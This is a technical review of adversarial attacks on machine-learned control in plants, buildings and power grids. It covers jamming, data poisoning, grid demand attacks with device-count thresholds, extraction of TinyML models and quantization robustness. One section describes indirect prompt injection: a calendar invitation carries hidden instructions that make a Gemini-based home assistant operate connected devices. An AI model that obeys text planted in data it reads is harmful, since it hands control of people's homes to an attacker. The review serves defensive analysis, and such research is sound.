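| Ordinary | L1 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary | L2 | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | L1 | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Adversarial | L2 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

A reward below 1 means that the lander crashed or flew out of view. Under attack, the ordinary agent's average reward fell below 1, but rewards varied widely, and in many runs it landed but failed to turn its engine off. The attack could change engine commands, which range from −1 to 1, by as much as 1, enough to shut off a main engine running at full power.

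Both adversarially trained agents scored slightly higher under attack than without one. The differences are smaller than the spread between runs, but they are plausible because these agents were trained only on an engine under attack. This training also lowered the L2 agent's reward in normal operation, which is how a plant runs nearly all the time.

Tan and colleagues tested each agent against the kind of attack it had trained on, so their results don't show how it would handle a different kind. *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of a secure vehicle controller trained against a single learned attacker. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites Korkmaz's finding that even the most robust video-game agents remained vulnerable to perturbations in certain directions.

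Blocking a signal can be as effective as falsifying it. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to crash a system while jamming its communication as rarely as possible. During a jam, the actuator keeps repeating its last command. They tested the attacker on a simulated pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a small drone, each with one conventional linear controller and three learned ones. It crashed every system in every episode, whichever controller was used. Jamming at regular intervals failed against the pendulum's linear controller in 97% of episodes, so the learned attacker's success depended mostly on when it jammed.

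The reactor example shows why a linear controller gives no protection against jamming. While the command is frozen, nothing counteracts the 20% growth per step. The bound on the deviation no longer applies, because it assumes a controller that responds at every step. A process that returns to normal by itself would be harder to crash this way than a pendulum or a drone.

### Safeguards outside the learned controller

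A safety shield is a separate program that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Schott and colleagues consider shields suitable for well-understood environments, where experts can specify the danger zones in advance. But a shield that relies on the same readings as the agent has the same weakness. If the thermometer reads too low, both will classify an overheated room as safe.

Limits on the commands themselves avoid this problem. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for hotel cooling that runs on a gateway in the building and sets each chilled-water valve every five minutes. A fixed rule lets a valve move by at most 10 percentage points per step from its last executed position, so going from fully closed to fully open takes at least 50 minutes, however wrong the readings are. The rule slows an attack and gives staff time to notice it,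 but a false reading that persists can still move the valve all the way.

The hotel system has a further safeguard that switches a unit back to giving only advice when the measured rate of violations reaches 60%. An attacker who falsifies the room temperature might hide the violations too. The system's forecaster also keeps learning from new data, with a cap on how far one cycle of corrupt readings can change it. Ali and colleagues argue that the next genuine reading then corrects it, but this assumes that the corrupt readings don't continue.

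The study did not test the system against an attacker. It ran the controller on 104 units in shadow mode, in which the software records its advice without carrying it out, so the study does not show how the controller affects comfort or energy use in a real building. Shadow mode is also useful for security tests, because an engineer can feed the controller false readings and see what it would have done, although the test leaves out the plant's response.

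In other work, the safeguard itself is a learned agent. In *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024), an attacker falsifies the temperature readings of many networked heating and cooling units to change how much power they draw. An agent trained against a simulated attacker then adjusts the thresholds at which the grid's voltage protection acts. The researchers tested it in real time with hardware connected to a simulator. They also give a theoretical argument that the defence works against any attacker, but it covers only attackers who fit their model of the contest. (The next section follows such disturbances through the grid.)

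### A controller built on false data

Engineers can also use recorded data to estimate how a plant responds, then design a controller from that estimate. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), the attacker corrupts only the recordings and never interferes with the running plant. The engineer then designs a controller that would stabilize the plant described by the false data but makes the real plant unstable.

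In the room example, suppose a is still 1 and one unit of cooling really lowers the temperature by 1 degree, but the false data make it look like 0.2. An engineer who wants bk = 0.5 will choose k = 2.5. The real bk is then 2.5, so each deviation is −1.5 times the last one, and the temperature swings further at every step even though the thermometers are accurate.

A more cautious engineer who chose k = 1 would have avoided this failure. In the paper, the attacker has the harder task of destabilizing the plant whatever design method the engineer uses. In a loop with one variable, the false data could do this by making cooling look like heating. Every gain that stabilizes the room described by the false data would then push the real room away from its target. An engineer would probably notice this reversal. A short trial of the cooling equipment, measured with an independent thermometer, would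 expose either error before the controller went into service.

### Language-model assistants that operate devices

Some home assistants now use a language model to turn requests into commands for lights, windows or heating. The model processes instructions and data as the same kind of text, so text planted in the data can act as an instruction. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated it on Google's Gemini-based assistant. The researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation, and the assistant later operated connected devices in the home after an ordinary reply from the user. The attacker needs only the ability to send an invitation, not gradients or access to a sensor. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), the planted text takes effect only when the user asks about their calendar, and even then not reliably. A rate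 limit like the one on the hotel's valves would slow this attack too, since it applies to all commands, whatever their origin. For devices that can cause harm, a separate confirmation that names the exact action would be safer, because an ordinary reply to the assistant would no longer be enough to trigger it.

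## When one wrong output becomes a system failure

A systemic failure spreads beyond the component where the wrong output occurred. The case that an adversarial perturbation could cause one rests on three premises:

- The false output changes an action, such as a command to a pump or a decision to buy electricity.
- Independent safeguards do not stop the action or its effects.
- The effect spreads, either through physical connections or because many devices make the same mistake at once.

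An attack causes a system failure only if it meets all three conditions. If each condition held for one attack in ten and they were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would cause a system failure. But the conditions are often related, because the false reading that causes a controller to make a mistake can also silence the alarm that should catch it.

Learned controllers satisfy the first premise most easily because their output is an action, whereas suppressing a detector's alarm does harm only if something else is wrong at the plant. Even a wrong action may have little effect, as Broda-Milian and colleagues showed with an untargeted attack on a battery controller. The argument therefore depends mostly on the safeguards and on how far the effect spreads.

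### Safeguards and the readings they use

Suppose an attacker makes the level reading of a sealed tank too low, so the controller keeps filling it. The plant may have several safeguards against this:

| Safeguard | What it does | Does the false reading defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit alarm | Alerts staff when a reading leaves a fixed range | Yes, if it uses the controller's level sensor |
| Interlock | Blocks a command under set conditions, such as filling a full tank | Yes, if the PLC applies it to the same reading; no, if a separate float switch cuts the pump's power |
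| Relief valve | Opens mechanically when the pressure gets too high | No, because it uses no data |
| Safety instrumented system | Shuts the process down through its own controller, sensors and valves | No, if its sensors really are separate |
| Operator | Notices the problem and steps in | Yes, if the operator sees only the SCADA display; no, if someone checks a gauge on the tank |

Suppose the plant relies on two safeguards, an alarm that staff miss one time in 10 and a separate high-level switch that fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, one controller error in 1,000 overfills the tank. If the alarm uses the falsified reading, it never sounds, and the figure becomes one in 100. If the PLC also does the switch's job using that reading, every such error overfills the tank, even though the design still lists two safeguards.

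Even when two safeguards use separate sensors, an attacker who can reach both through the same maintenance computer may disable them together. Engineers usually estimate the safeguards' failure rates from random faults, so the estimates may not account for such an attack.

Power grids use both local and shared data for protection. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) lists nine common protection schemes. Five, such as relays that disconnect a line when its current is too high, act only on local measurements. The other four, which include automatic load shedding, can also use data that SCADA collects from the whole grid. *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues, 2025) also describes load shedding and frequency control as dependent on the communication network. An attacker who can falsify the shared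 data might keep a protection scheme from acting, or make it cut off customers when nothing is wrong.

Safeguards respond only to dangerous conditions, so a controller that wastes energy or slowly wears out a pump may never trigger one. Even when a safeguard works, the result can be expensive. In the poisoning experiments of Kravchik and colleagues, the attacker aimed to shut down a simulated chemical plant. A shutdown keeps a disturbance from becoming an explosion, but it also stops production.

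### A thousand devices with the same model

In a common-cause failure, many devices fail for the same reason, even if they are not physically connected. Suppose 1,000 devices each have a 1% chance of failing under attack. If they fail independently, about 10 will fail. If they all run the same model and receive the same perturbation, the expected number is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 99% chance that none do.

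The table adds a case in which only a tenth of each device's risk comes from a shared cause.

| Cause of failure | Expected failures | Chance that 30 or more fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | About 1 in 5 million | Practically zero |
| One tenth shared | 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Entirely shared | 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Even a small shared cause makes a mass failure thousands of times more likely. An average such as 99% robust accuracy doesn't show this, because that average is the same in every row.

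The difference matters when the larger system can absorb a few failures but not many. Ten home batteries charging at the wrong time would have no noticeable effect on a grid, but several hundred thousand could use up its reserves. An attacker can also try more than once. If each new perturbation had an independent 1% chance of working on every device, 69 attempts would give the attacker an even chance of success.

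### One perturbation for many inputs

Devices that run the same model read different data, so a perturbation made for one may not work on another. A universal perturbation is a single δ that makes the model wrong on most inputs of a given kind. The attacker can compute it in advance from sample data and add it to readings they have never seen, whereas an ordinary perturbation requires them to know the exact input.

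For a linear model, the worst perturbation is universal, meaning it is the same for every input. The fifty-sensor detector from the first section applies the same weights to every row of data, so the same small changes always lower the score by 0.1. This silences an alarm only if the score was less than 0.1 above the threshold. If 1,000 such detectors had scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 above the threshold, the perturbation would silence about 250 of them. Among real devices, a shared perturbation is therefore likely to make some fail, but not all.

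Neural networks are harder to attack with a single perturbation, because the gradients for different inputs often point in conflicting directions. The single perturbations that Nishad and colleagues computed still worked on about half of SWaT rows and 12% of WADI rows. If those rates held across 1,000 devices, roughly 500 would fail at once at the SWaT rate, or 120 at the WADI rate.

That would be a large common-cause failure, but the evidence comes from white-box attacks that caused false alarms, and all the rows for each test came from a single plant. Machines at different sites would probably vary more than the rows of one recording.

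The turbofan experiments of Mode and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about forecasting models, because the same small offset greatly increased a network's average error over 37 engines. The average doesn't show how many engines had badly wrong forecasts, but it was probably more than one or two.

The attacker also has to deliver the perturbation to every device, for example through a compromised broker or firmware update. If the devices run different models, the perturbation must also work on each of them. Ghosh and colleagues found this kind of transfer easy between some detectors and apparently hard between others.

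### How a sudden change in demand spreads through a grid

The power grid is a hard case for the argument because it physically connects millions of devices but also has many automatic protections. All the large generators on a connected grid turn in step, at a rate that corresponds to 50 or 60 hertz. If demand suddenly exceeds supply by ΔP, the generators slow down, and the frequency initially changes at a rate of

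df/dt = −f₀ · ΔP / (2E),

where f₀ is the normal frequency and E is the kinetic energy of the rotating machines, known as the grid's inertia. Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, report that Great Britain's operator now aims to keep E above 96 gigajoules, down from 140 in 2022. With 140 gigajoules, a sudden extra demand of 1 gigawatt makes the frequency fall by 0.18 hertz per second at first. With 96, it falls by 0.26.

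If the frequency stays too low, relays disconnect generators to protect them, which makes the shortage worse. Under-frequency load shedding is meant to act before that, automatically cutting off blocks of customers, but not hospitals, until demand matches supply.

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) models an attack in which someone takes over many air conditioners and water heaters and switches them on together. In a nine-bus model of the western US grid, a 30% rise in demand made every generator disconnect within ten seconds. In a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a rise of only 1%, which would take about 210,000 air conditioners, started a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86% of demand went unmet.

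In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied by simulating a real North American grid with more than 5,000 buses, including its protections.

| Sudden change in demand | Result |
|---|---|
| +1% | Frequency falls from 60 to 59.875 hertz; no protection acts |
| +10% | Load shedding cuts 5% of demand; no further lines become overloaded |
| +30% | Load shedding cuts up to 25% of demand in the worst-hit areas; parts of the grid run at different frequencies |
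| −30% | A quarter of generation disconnects; frequency returns to nearly 60 hertz |

None of these attacks caused a complete blackout, although the 30% increase would take about 24 million air conditioners.

Load shedding explains part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues raised demand by 15% in the nine-bus model. All the generators disconnected without load shedding, but the grid stabilized when load shedding cut 15% of demand.

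The studies also treat overloaded lines differently. According to Huang and colleagues, the earlier cascade model removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity. They instead used a relay formula in which a line carrying current I trips after

T = 0.14 · Tₚ / ((I/I_th)^0.02 − 1) seconds,

with Tₚ = 0.05 and I_th set at twice the line's rating. A line at three times its rating trips in 0.9 seconds, but one at 1.9 times its rating never trips. Real lines probably fall between these assumptions, since an overloaded line heats up, sags and may touch a tree. The generous setting didn't affect the results for increases of 1% and 10%, which caused no new overloads. It might have affected those for the 30% attacks, which Huang and colleagues describe only in terms of frequency.

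Their strongest objection to the Polish result is that the N-1 criterion requires grids to keep running after losing any single component. Texas, for instance, keeps 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, and 1% of its peak demand is only 700 megawatts. A grid that collapses after a 1% increase in demand probably violates the criterion. Soltan and colleagues had argued in advance, correctly, that extra demand loads the lines differently from a lost generator, but a 1% increase spread evenly over the grid should add only about 1% to the flow on most lines.

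Huang and colleagues did not rerun the Polish case, and they could not name the grid they used, so other researchers can't easily check their results. They also assume every protection works as designed, although they note that some real blackouts began because a misconfigured device failed to act. For operators who don't want to rely on protections alone, *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* proposes ways of setting generators so that a demand attack causes no line overloads, or only ones the operator can quickly clear.

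### Attacks on the weakest part of the grid

Both of these studies mostly spread the extra demand across the whole grid, whereas Shekari and colleagues concentrated it on three nodes at a time. They simulated the New England grid as 39 nodes and tried all 9,139 combinations of three. Only five or six combinations gave the attacker a reasonable chance of causing a blackout, so a random choice would almost always fail. But an attacker with a map of the grid and public data on supply and demand could estimate which nodes were closest to instability.

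Load shedding failed to stop these attacks because it cut demand evenly across the grid, while the shortage was local. Distant generators could not deliver enough power to the area, and voltage collapsed about ten seconds after the attack began.

The attacker controlled 150,000 devices of 3 kilowatts each, equal to about 7% of the grid's demand. Switching on only the devices at three nodes added about 35 megawatts, or 0.6% of demand. It is surprising that such a small increase could bring down a grid that meets the N-1 criterion, so the objection to the Polish result may apply here too. Shekari and colleagues reply in general terms that grids often run close to their stability limits.

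The researchers also tested a defence that cuts demand first where the voltage is falling fastest. This sharply reduced the attack's success and let the simulated grid recover. An average error of 5% in the public data also reduced the performance of the better attack by about 26%.

Voltage problems can also spread on a smaller scale. *Environmental Rate Manipulation Attacks on Power Grid Security* (2025) simulates an attack that destroys a chip in a solar inverter on a 13-bus distribution network. Without this 100-kilowatt source, the other generators have to make up the shortfall, and the voltage drops. The lower voltage makes it harder for the network to deliver reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage, so the voltage drops further. The attack damages hardware and does not involve a learned model.

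### How much demand an attacker would have to change

Maksud and Lakshminarayana estimated the threshold for Great Britain with an open model released by the grid operator. With total demand of about 40 gigawatts and no batteries to support the frequency, a sudden increase of 1,027 megawatts, or 2.6%, was enough to trigger load shedding. This disconnected 5% of demand and the grid stabilized, so the threshold is for a controlled outage, not a national blackout.

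Adding fast-responding batteries raised the threshold to 1,431 megawatts with 400 megawatts of batteries, 1,541 with 500, and 1,633 with 600. Each additional megawatt of battery capacity therefore let the grid absorb about one more megawatt of attack.

The frequency figures appear to contain a labelling error. Maksud and Lakshminarayana give the steepest fall in the 1,027-megawatt case as 0.195 "per unit" per second, which would be nearly 10 hertz per second, but the frequency took over a minute and a half to fall by 1.2 hertz. If the unit is hertz per second instead, the figure agrees with the formula for a grid with about 132 gigajoules of inertia.

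### From hijacked devices to misled controllers

These grid attacks hijack or damage devices rather than fool models. The grid responds to a change in demand the same way whatever caused it, so the thresholds also apply to attacks on learned controllers. But we can't infer from these attacks how easily an attacker could produce such a change by misleading a controller. A hijacked heater switches on when the attacker commands it, while a misled controller can only do what its equipment allows, so it can't charge a battery that is already full.

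If a home battery switches from supplying 5 kilowatts to charging at 5 kilowatts, demand on the grid rises by 10 kilowatts. About 103,000 such batteries would have to switch at nearly the same moment to reach the British threshold of 1,027 megawatts. Broda-Milian and colleagues likewise expect that causing a blackout would require attacking many buildings or one very large consumer, such as an industrial park.

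An attacker with enough access to falsify readings separately on 100,000 devices could probably switch the devices on directly. Systemic failure is more plausible if the devices share a data feed. The controller that Broda-Milian and colleagues attacked reads electricity prices, weather and forecasts of both, which many homes could receive from the same supplier. One false feed could then reach all those homes without a break-in at any of them. However, the attacker in that study could also alter readings from inside the building, so the results don't show how much false prices and weather could do alone. A perturbation might not be necessary, since a falsely low price could also make ordinary controllers charge at the same time.

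Wrong forecasts affect the grid more slowly. If a forecast is too low, the operator schedules too little generation and has to buy the rest from reserve generators, which usually cost more. In a simulation by Soltan and colleagues, 5% more demand than expected at peak hours raised generation costs by 20%. A forecast that is about 5% too low should have the same effect when demand is normal.

Such an error could also reduce the grid's safety margin. At a peak demand of 70 gigawatts, like that of Texas, the gap would be 3.5 gigawatts, more than the 2.7 gigawatts held in reserve for the nuclear units. Operators would normally have minutes or hours to notice the gap and start more generators. If a large power station failed before the extra generators started, operators might have to cut off customers.

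Soltan and colleagues' simulation starts with a change in demand. In the simulated network that Chung and Zhang attacked in 2026, false readings led a learned controller to let voltages go outside their limits. Whether a voltage violation becomes an outage depends on relays, neighbouring generators and load shedding. A simulation that included both the controller and these protections could trace the effects of a false reading through to any loss of power.

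Manufacturers can make it harder for many devices to act together by building in delays, as Maksud and Lakshminarayana suggest. When they added the same 1,541 megawatts in three steps over five seconds instead of all at once, load shedding began after 85 seconds instead of 28. An attack of 881 megawatts no longer pushed the frequency out of its normal range. A different random delay in each device, perhaps of several minutes, would spread out the change in demand much further and make little difference to someone charging a car overnight.

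## Models on small devices: does compression help or hurt robustness?

Many connected sensors run a model themselves instead of sending every reading to a server. The processor is often a microcontroller, a cheap low-power chip with little memory, and running machine learning on such chips is called TinyML. Developers compress a neural network to fit it on the chip, usually by quantization, which stores the network's numbers at low precision. A network with 100,000 parameters takes up 400 kilobytes at the usual 32 bits per number and 100 kilobytes at 8 bits. Another method, pruning, removes connections that contribute little to the output.

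Compression changes how a network responds to small input changes, so it could make adversarial perturbations more or less effective. Early tests suggested that 8-bit networks resist several attacks far better than full-precision ones, but much of that resistance disappears when the attacker uses a different method.

### Rounding a pressure reading to 8 bits

Eight bits can represent 256 different whole numbers. Quantization turns a value x into one of them:

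q = round(x/s) + z,

where s is the size of one step and z is the whole number that stands for zero. Values outside the range go to the nearest end of it. For a pressure sensor that reads from 0 to 10.2 bar, with z = 0, the 255 steps are 0.04 bar each.

| Pressure reading | Divided by 0.04 | Stored number | Pressure the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 (true value) | 125.00 | 125 | 5.00 |
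| 5.01 | 125.25 | 125 | 5.00 |
| 5.03 | 125.75 | 126 | 5.04 |

A perturbation of 0.01 bar disappears in rounding, but one of 0.03 bar moves the reading to the next step, so the network receives a change of 0.04 bar, a third more than the attacker made.

The result also depends on the original reading. If the true pressure is 5.015 bar, adding 0.01 bar is enough to move the stored number from 125 to 126. For readings spread evenly between the steps, a perturbation of 0.01 bar disappears three-quarters of the time and becomes 0.04 bar the rest of the time, so its average size is still 0.01 bar. In a detector that adds up many sensors, rounding the inputs makes the attacker's total effect less predictable but no smaller on average. An attacker who knows the exact readings can benefit from rounding by altering only those close to a rounding threshold.

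The pixel values in photographs are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the network rounds its inputs to the same 256 steps, every clean pixel lies exactly on a step, and rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. Many sensors measure more finely, so their readings fall between steps, and image tests may exaggerate how much rounding protects sensor data.

Most of the attacks in earlier sections are too large for rounding to remove. CorrShift moved signals by 1% of their range, or about two and a half steps. Even the 0.02% offset that misled the turbofan forecasts would be about six steps for a temperature that varies between 640 and 645 degrees.

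### When an attack can't find a direction

A quantized network typically rounds its weights and the outputs of its layers, called activations, so its output changes in steps as the input changes. The gradient is zero between steps and undefined at them, which leaves FGSM and PGD without a useful gradient for computing their perturbations.

An attacker who can only query the network might estimate the gradient by trying one value slightly above x and one slightly below:

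(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h.

Suppose f returns the rounded pressure unchanged, so the true overall slope is 1. At 5.00 bar with h = 0.01, both trial values round to 5.00, so the estimated slope is 0. At 5.019 bar with h = 0.002, one trial value rounds to 5.04 and the other to 5.00, so the estimate is 10, which is also too far from the true slope to be useful.

This is gradient masking, where an attack fails because the gradient gives no useful direction, although a harmful perturbation exists. In the example, a false reading of 6 bar would mislead the network as much with rounding as without it. The attacker can often avoid the problem by computing a perturbation on a smooth, full-precision copy and applying it to the quantized network. If this does more damage than attacking the quantized network directly, the direct attack was probably a poor test.

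Gradient masking depends on which values the developer rounds. According to Costa and Pinto's summary in *David and Goliath* (2024), the early study *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found that rounding the activations could make gradients vanish or explode, while rounding only the weights did not.

### The evidence that 8-bit networks resist attack

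Costa and Pinto tested ten attacks on three image classifiers built for microcontrollers. One sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, one detects whether a person is in the picture, and one recognizes coffee plant diseases. They trained each network at full precision and then quantized it to 16 and 8 bits. The table shows the CIFAR-10 network's percentage accuracy when they attacked each version directly.

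| Attack | What the attacker sees | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.3 | 88.2 | 87.5 |
| ZOO | Confidence scores | 24.7 | 72.0 | 87.5 |
| Square (L-infinity) | Confidence scores | 6.1 | 16.4 | 82.3 |
| GeoDA | Final label only | 11.0 | 22.0 | 13.0 |
| Boundary | Final label only | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

ZOO estimates the gradient with the two-sided formula above. Square adds random squares of altered pixels and keeps those that increase the network's error. The 8-bit network looks almost immune to both. The Boundary attack instead starts from an input that the network already gets wrong and moves it toward the original image for as long as the error persists. It left the 8-bit network less accurate than the full-precision one.

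Masking explains much of the contrast. On the 8-bit network, ZOO produced an average perturbation of zero by every measure, so it left the inputs unchanged. When Costa and Pinto instead ran the Square attack on the full-precision network and transferred the result to the 8-bit network, its accuracy fell to 29.9%, compared with 82.3% under the direct attack. They also estimated gradients for all three versions and found that the share of zeros rose from 70% at full precision to 88% at 8 bits.

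They argue that quantization also provides some real protection by increasing the distance between a typical input and the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. Part of their evidence is that the Boundary attack needed much larger perturbations at 8 bits, with an average L2 norm of 1.38 instead of 0.19.

The transfer results make it very unlikely that quantization moved the decision boundary seven times farther from the images. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, produced perturbations on the full-precision network with an average L2 norm of only 0.17, and these cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. For most images, a harmful perturbation therefore existed at about an eighth of the size that the Boundary attack found. The decision boundary may be somewhat farther away after quantization, but most of the extra distortion probably arises because the Boundary attack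 searches poorly when the network's output changes in steps.

Some perturbations transferred less well than AutoAttack's. The next table covers four attacks that Costa and Pinto computed on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network. The second column shows their distortion figures converted to an average change per pixel value, assuming 255 steps between black and white.

| Attack | Average change, in 8-bit steps | Accuracy at 32 bits | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
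|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.3 | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| Boundary | 0.7 | 7.7 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| AutoAttack | 0.8 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner (L-infinity) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |

The DeepFool row looks like the pressure example, since a change of 0.3 steps would mostly vanish and one of 0.8 steps would mostly become a full step. But rounding the input can't be the whole explanation. Steps at 16 bits are about 256 times finer, so almost nothing should vanish, yet DeepFool and the Boundary attack still lost much of their effect. Both attacks look for the smallest change that produces an error, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where a slight difference between the two networks can put it back on the correct side. An attacker who plans to transfer a perturbation can allow for this by making it a little larger than necessary.

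Costa and Pinto offer another explanation for poor transfer, that the gradients of the full-precision and quantized networks point in unrelated directions. For CIFAR-10 they measured a cosine similarity of 0.00, meaning the gradients are at right angles. This is hard to reconcile with the AutoAttack results, because that attack relies heavily on the full-precision gradients yet worked almost equally well at every precision. They also measured 0.00 at 16 bits, where the network should be nearly identical to the original. One possible cause is an error in converting the quantized networks back to full precision for this measurement.

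The person detector shows that testing with only one attack can be misleading. Its accuracy under the Boundary attack was 91% at every precision, including 32 bits, so rounding does not explain the result. The Carlini–Wagner attack, transferred from the full-precision version, reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy to 3.3%.

### Copying a model through the device's own pins

All these transfer tests give the attacker the full-precision version of the target network. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who has only the device. This attacker has temporary physical access to it, bypasses the camera and feeds digital images into the chip's input. The attacker doesn't know the network's architecture or weights and sees only its final answer, for example from a pin whose voltage rises when the device detects something. Power consumption or the timing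 of Wi-Fi packets could reveal the same answer.

The attacker first builds a surrogate by taking a network pretrained on a large photograph collection and training it on the device's outputs for 50,000 images. The attacker then runs FGSM or PGD on the surrogate, which has no quantization steps to mask the gradients. The best CIFAR-10 surrogate matched the 8-bit target's predictions on 83.8% of images.

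The attackers used an ε of 8/255, or eight steps of an 8-bit pixel, on 1,000 test images. The table shows the target's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Precision of the target | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 85.3 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 84.8 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Person detection | 8-bit | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.7 |
| Person detection | 32-bit | 86.5 | 75.5 | 74.4 |

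In Huckelberry and colleagues' experiments, PGD cut the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network by 44.6 percentage points at full precision and 47.3 points at 8 bits. With 1,000 images, a gap that small could be due to chance. The results therefore don't support their conclusion that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware.

The researchers argue that their extraction attack beats direct attacks such as ZOO and Square on 8-bit networks but loses to them on full-precision ones. The extraction attack performs about the same on both, and the difference arises because masking disables the direct attacks at 8 bits. The experiment is better evidence that quantization gives little protection against an attacker with a surrogate model.

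The attack did much less damage to person detection, where at best it cut accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4%. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class network has a simpler decision boundary that is harder to cross. But the transferred Carlini–Wagner attack nearly wiped out accuracy on the same benchmark task with smaller changes, so a poor surrogate is a more likely cause. The surrogate agreed with the target at most 82.1% of the time, which is low for a yes-or-no question, where random guessing would agree half the time. Its accuracy was at most 72%, compared with about 86% for the target.

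Access to the original weights therefore makes attacks much more effective. With them, AutoAttack reduced the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 9.8% using changes about a tenth as large as those in the extraction attack. A manufacturer that quantizes a publicly available network and installs it unchanged gives every attacker access to those weights.

### How long extraction takes

Huckelberry and colleagues estimated how long 50,000 queries would take on three microcontroller boards by timing 1,000 queries on each. For CIFAR-10, the fastest board would take half an hour and the slowest 3.4 hours. The camera limited the fastest board because it delivers at most 30 images a second. Direct attacks that use only the model's output label need thousands of queries for each image, so attacking 1,000 images would take millions of queries.

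A slow industrial sensor would limit the attacker more. If a device accepts one reading per second, 50,000 queries take 14 hours, and if it wakes only every five minutes to save its battery, they take almost six months. Temporary access to an installed device would then be too short. The attacker could still buy several units of the same product and query them in parallel, provided they run the same model.

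The experiment also gave the attacker the target's training images, without their labels. Similar images are easy to find for a doorbell camera, but recordings from a pump or a boiler would be harder to get.

After building the surrogate, the attacker still has to deliver the perturbation to the target device. Huckelberry and colleagues warn that a reusable physical perturbation, such as a sticker that hides a car from a parking monitor, could work on every device with the same model, but they tested only digital changes computed separately for each image.

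### Adversarial patches survive rounding

An adversarial patch is a small, high-contrast square that makes a classifier misread the whole picture. It changes a few pixels by a large amount, so rounding to 8 bits barely affects it. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) computed patches on full-precision networks and tested them on quantized versions. They used two kinds of patch, LAVAN and GAP, each covering 36 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The table shows how often the patches succeeded when the target used 8-bit dynamic quantization, which sets the step size while the network runs.

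| Network | Patch | Success at 32 bits | Success at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | LAVAN | 86% | 84% |
| VGG-16 | LAVAN | 87% | 72% |
| ResNet-20 | GAP | 85% | 54% |
| VGG-16 | GAP | 96% | 42% |

Guesmi and colleagues report that patches keep a success rate above 70% even at 2 bits, which is true of many of their tests but not all. The table shows two exceptions, and another is the GAP patch on a 2-bit VGG-16, which succeeded 48.9% of the time. Quantization evidently weakens some patches, but even a success rate near 50% would be serious in a safety system.

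In sensor data, the counterpart of a patch is a large false value on one or two signals. Rounding to 8 bits will not remove a change of half a sensor's range, which is about 127 steps, but a range limit or a check against another sensor might.

Their tests of ordinary PGD point to a further distinction. A developer can quantize a finished network, as Costa and Pinto did, or simulate the rounding during training so that the network adapts to it. Accuracy in per cent was:

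| ε | Full precision | Quantized after training | Rounding simulated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 | 71.8 | 74.9 |
| 0.015 | 8.0 | 15.5 | 58.6 |
| 0.03 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 52.6 |

Quantizing a network after training gave almost no protection, but simulating the rounding during training appears to have helped a great deal. Part of that gain could come from gradient masking, since training with rounding may make the network's gradients less useful to PGD. Testing the network on perturbations computed from the full-precision network would help settle this.

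Guesmi and colleagues propose QADT-R, a form of adversarial training. At each training step, it picks a random precision from 2 to 32 bits and trains the network on images with patches made for that precision. It also adds random disturbances to the gradients. For an 8-bit network on CIFAR-10, QADT-R cut the success rate of LAVAN patches to 24.2%, compared with 46.7% for an earlier defence trained on patches at a fixed precision. With patches of a kind not used in training, the success rate was 26.7% for QADT-R and 73.7% for the earlier defence. Accuracy on unpatched images was 84.3% with QADT-R, down from 87.8% with no defence.

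This result is promising but has two weaknesses. First, the added disturbances are meant to make patches harder to optimize, which is a deliberate form of gradient masking, so a fair test would use an attack adapted to the defence. Second, the effect of precision is inconsistent. In the main comparison, the attack success rate against QADT-R falls from 28.5% at 32 bits to 19.3% at 2 bits, but in a separate test of the method's components on the same image collection, it rises from 24.8% to 31.3%.

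### Does quantization amplify attacks on language models?

Language models that operate home devices are also moving onto local hardware, where memory limits often force developers to use 4-bit precision. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that this makes attacks stronger. It argues that each layer adds a rounding error, and that these errors combine with an adversarial perturbation and grow until they change the output.

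Rounding errors can increase a perturbation, as the pressure reading of 5.03 bar shows on a small scale, but they can also reduce it. They would consistently help the attacker only if the attacker chose the perturbation with the rounding in mind. To show amplification, an experiment would have to apply the same perturbations to a model before and after quantization and measure how the change grows from layer to layer.

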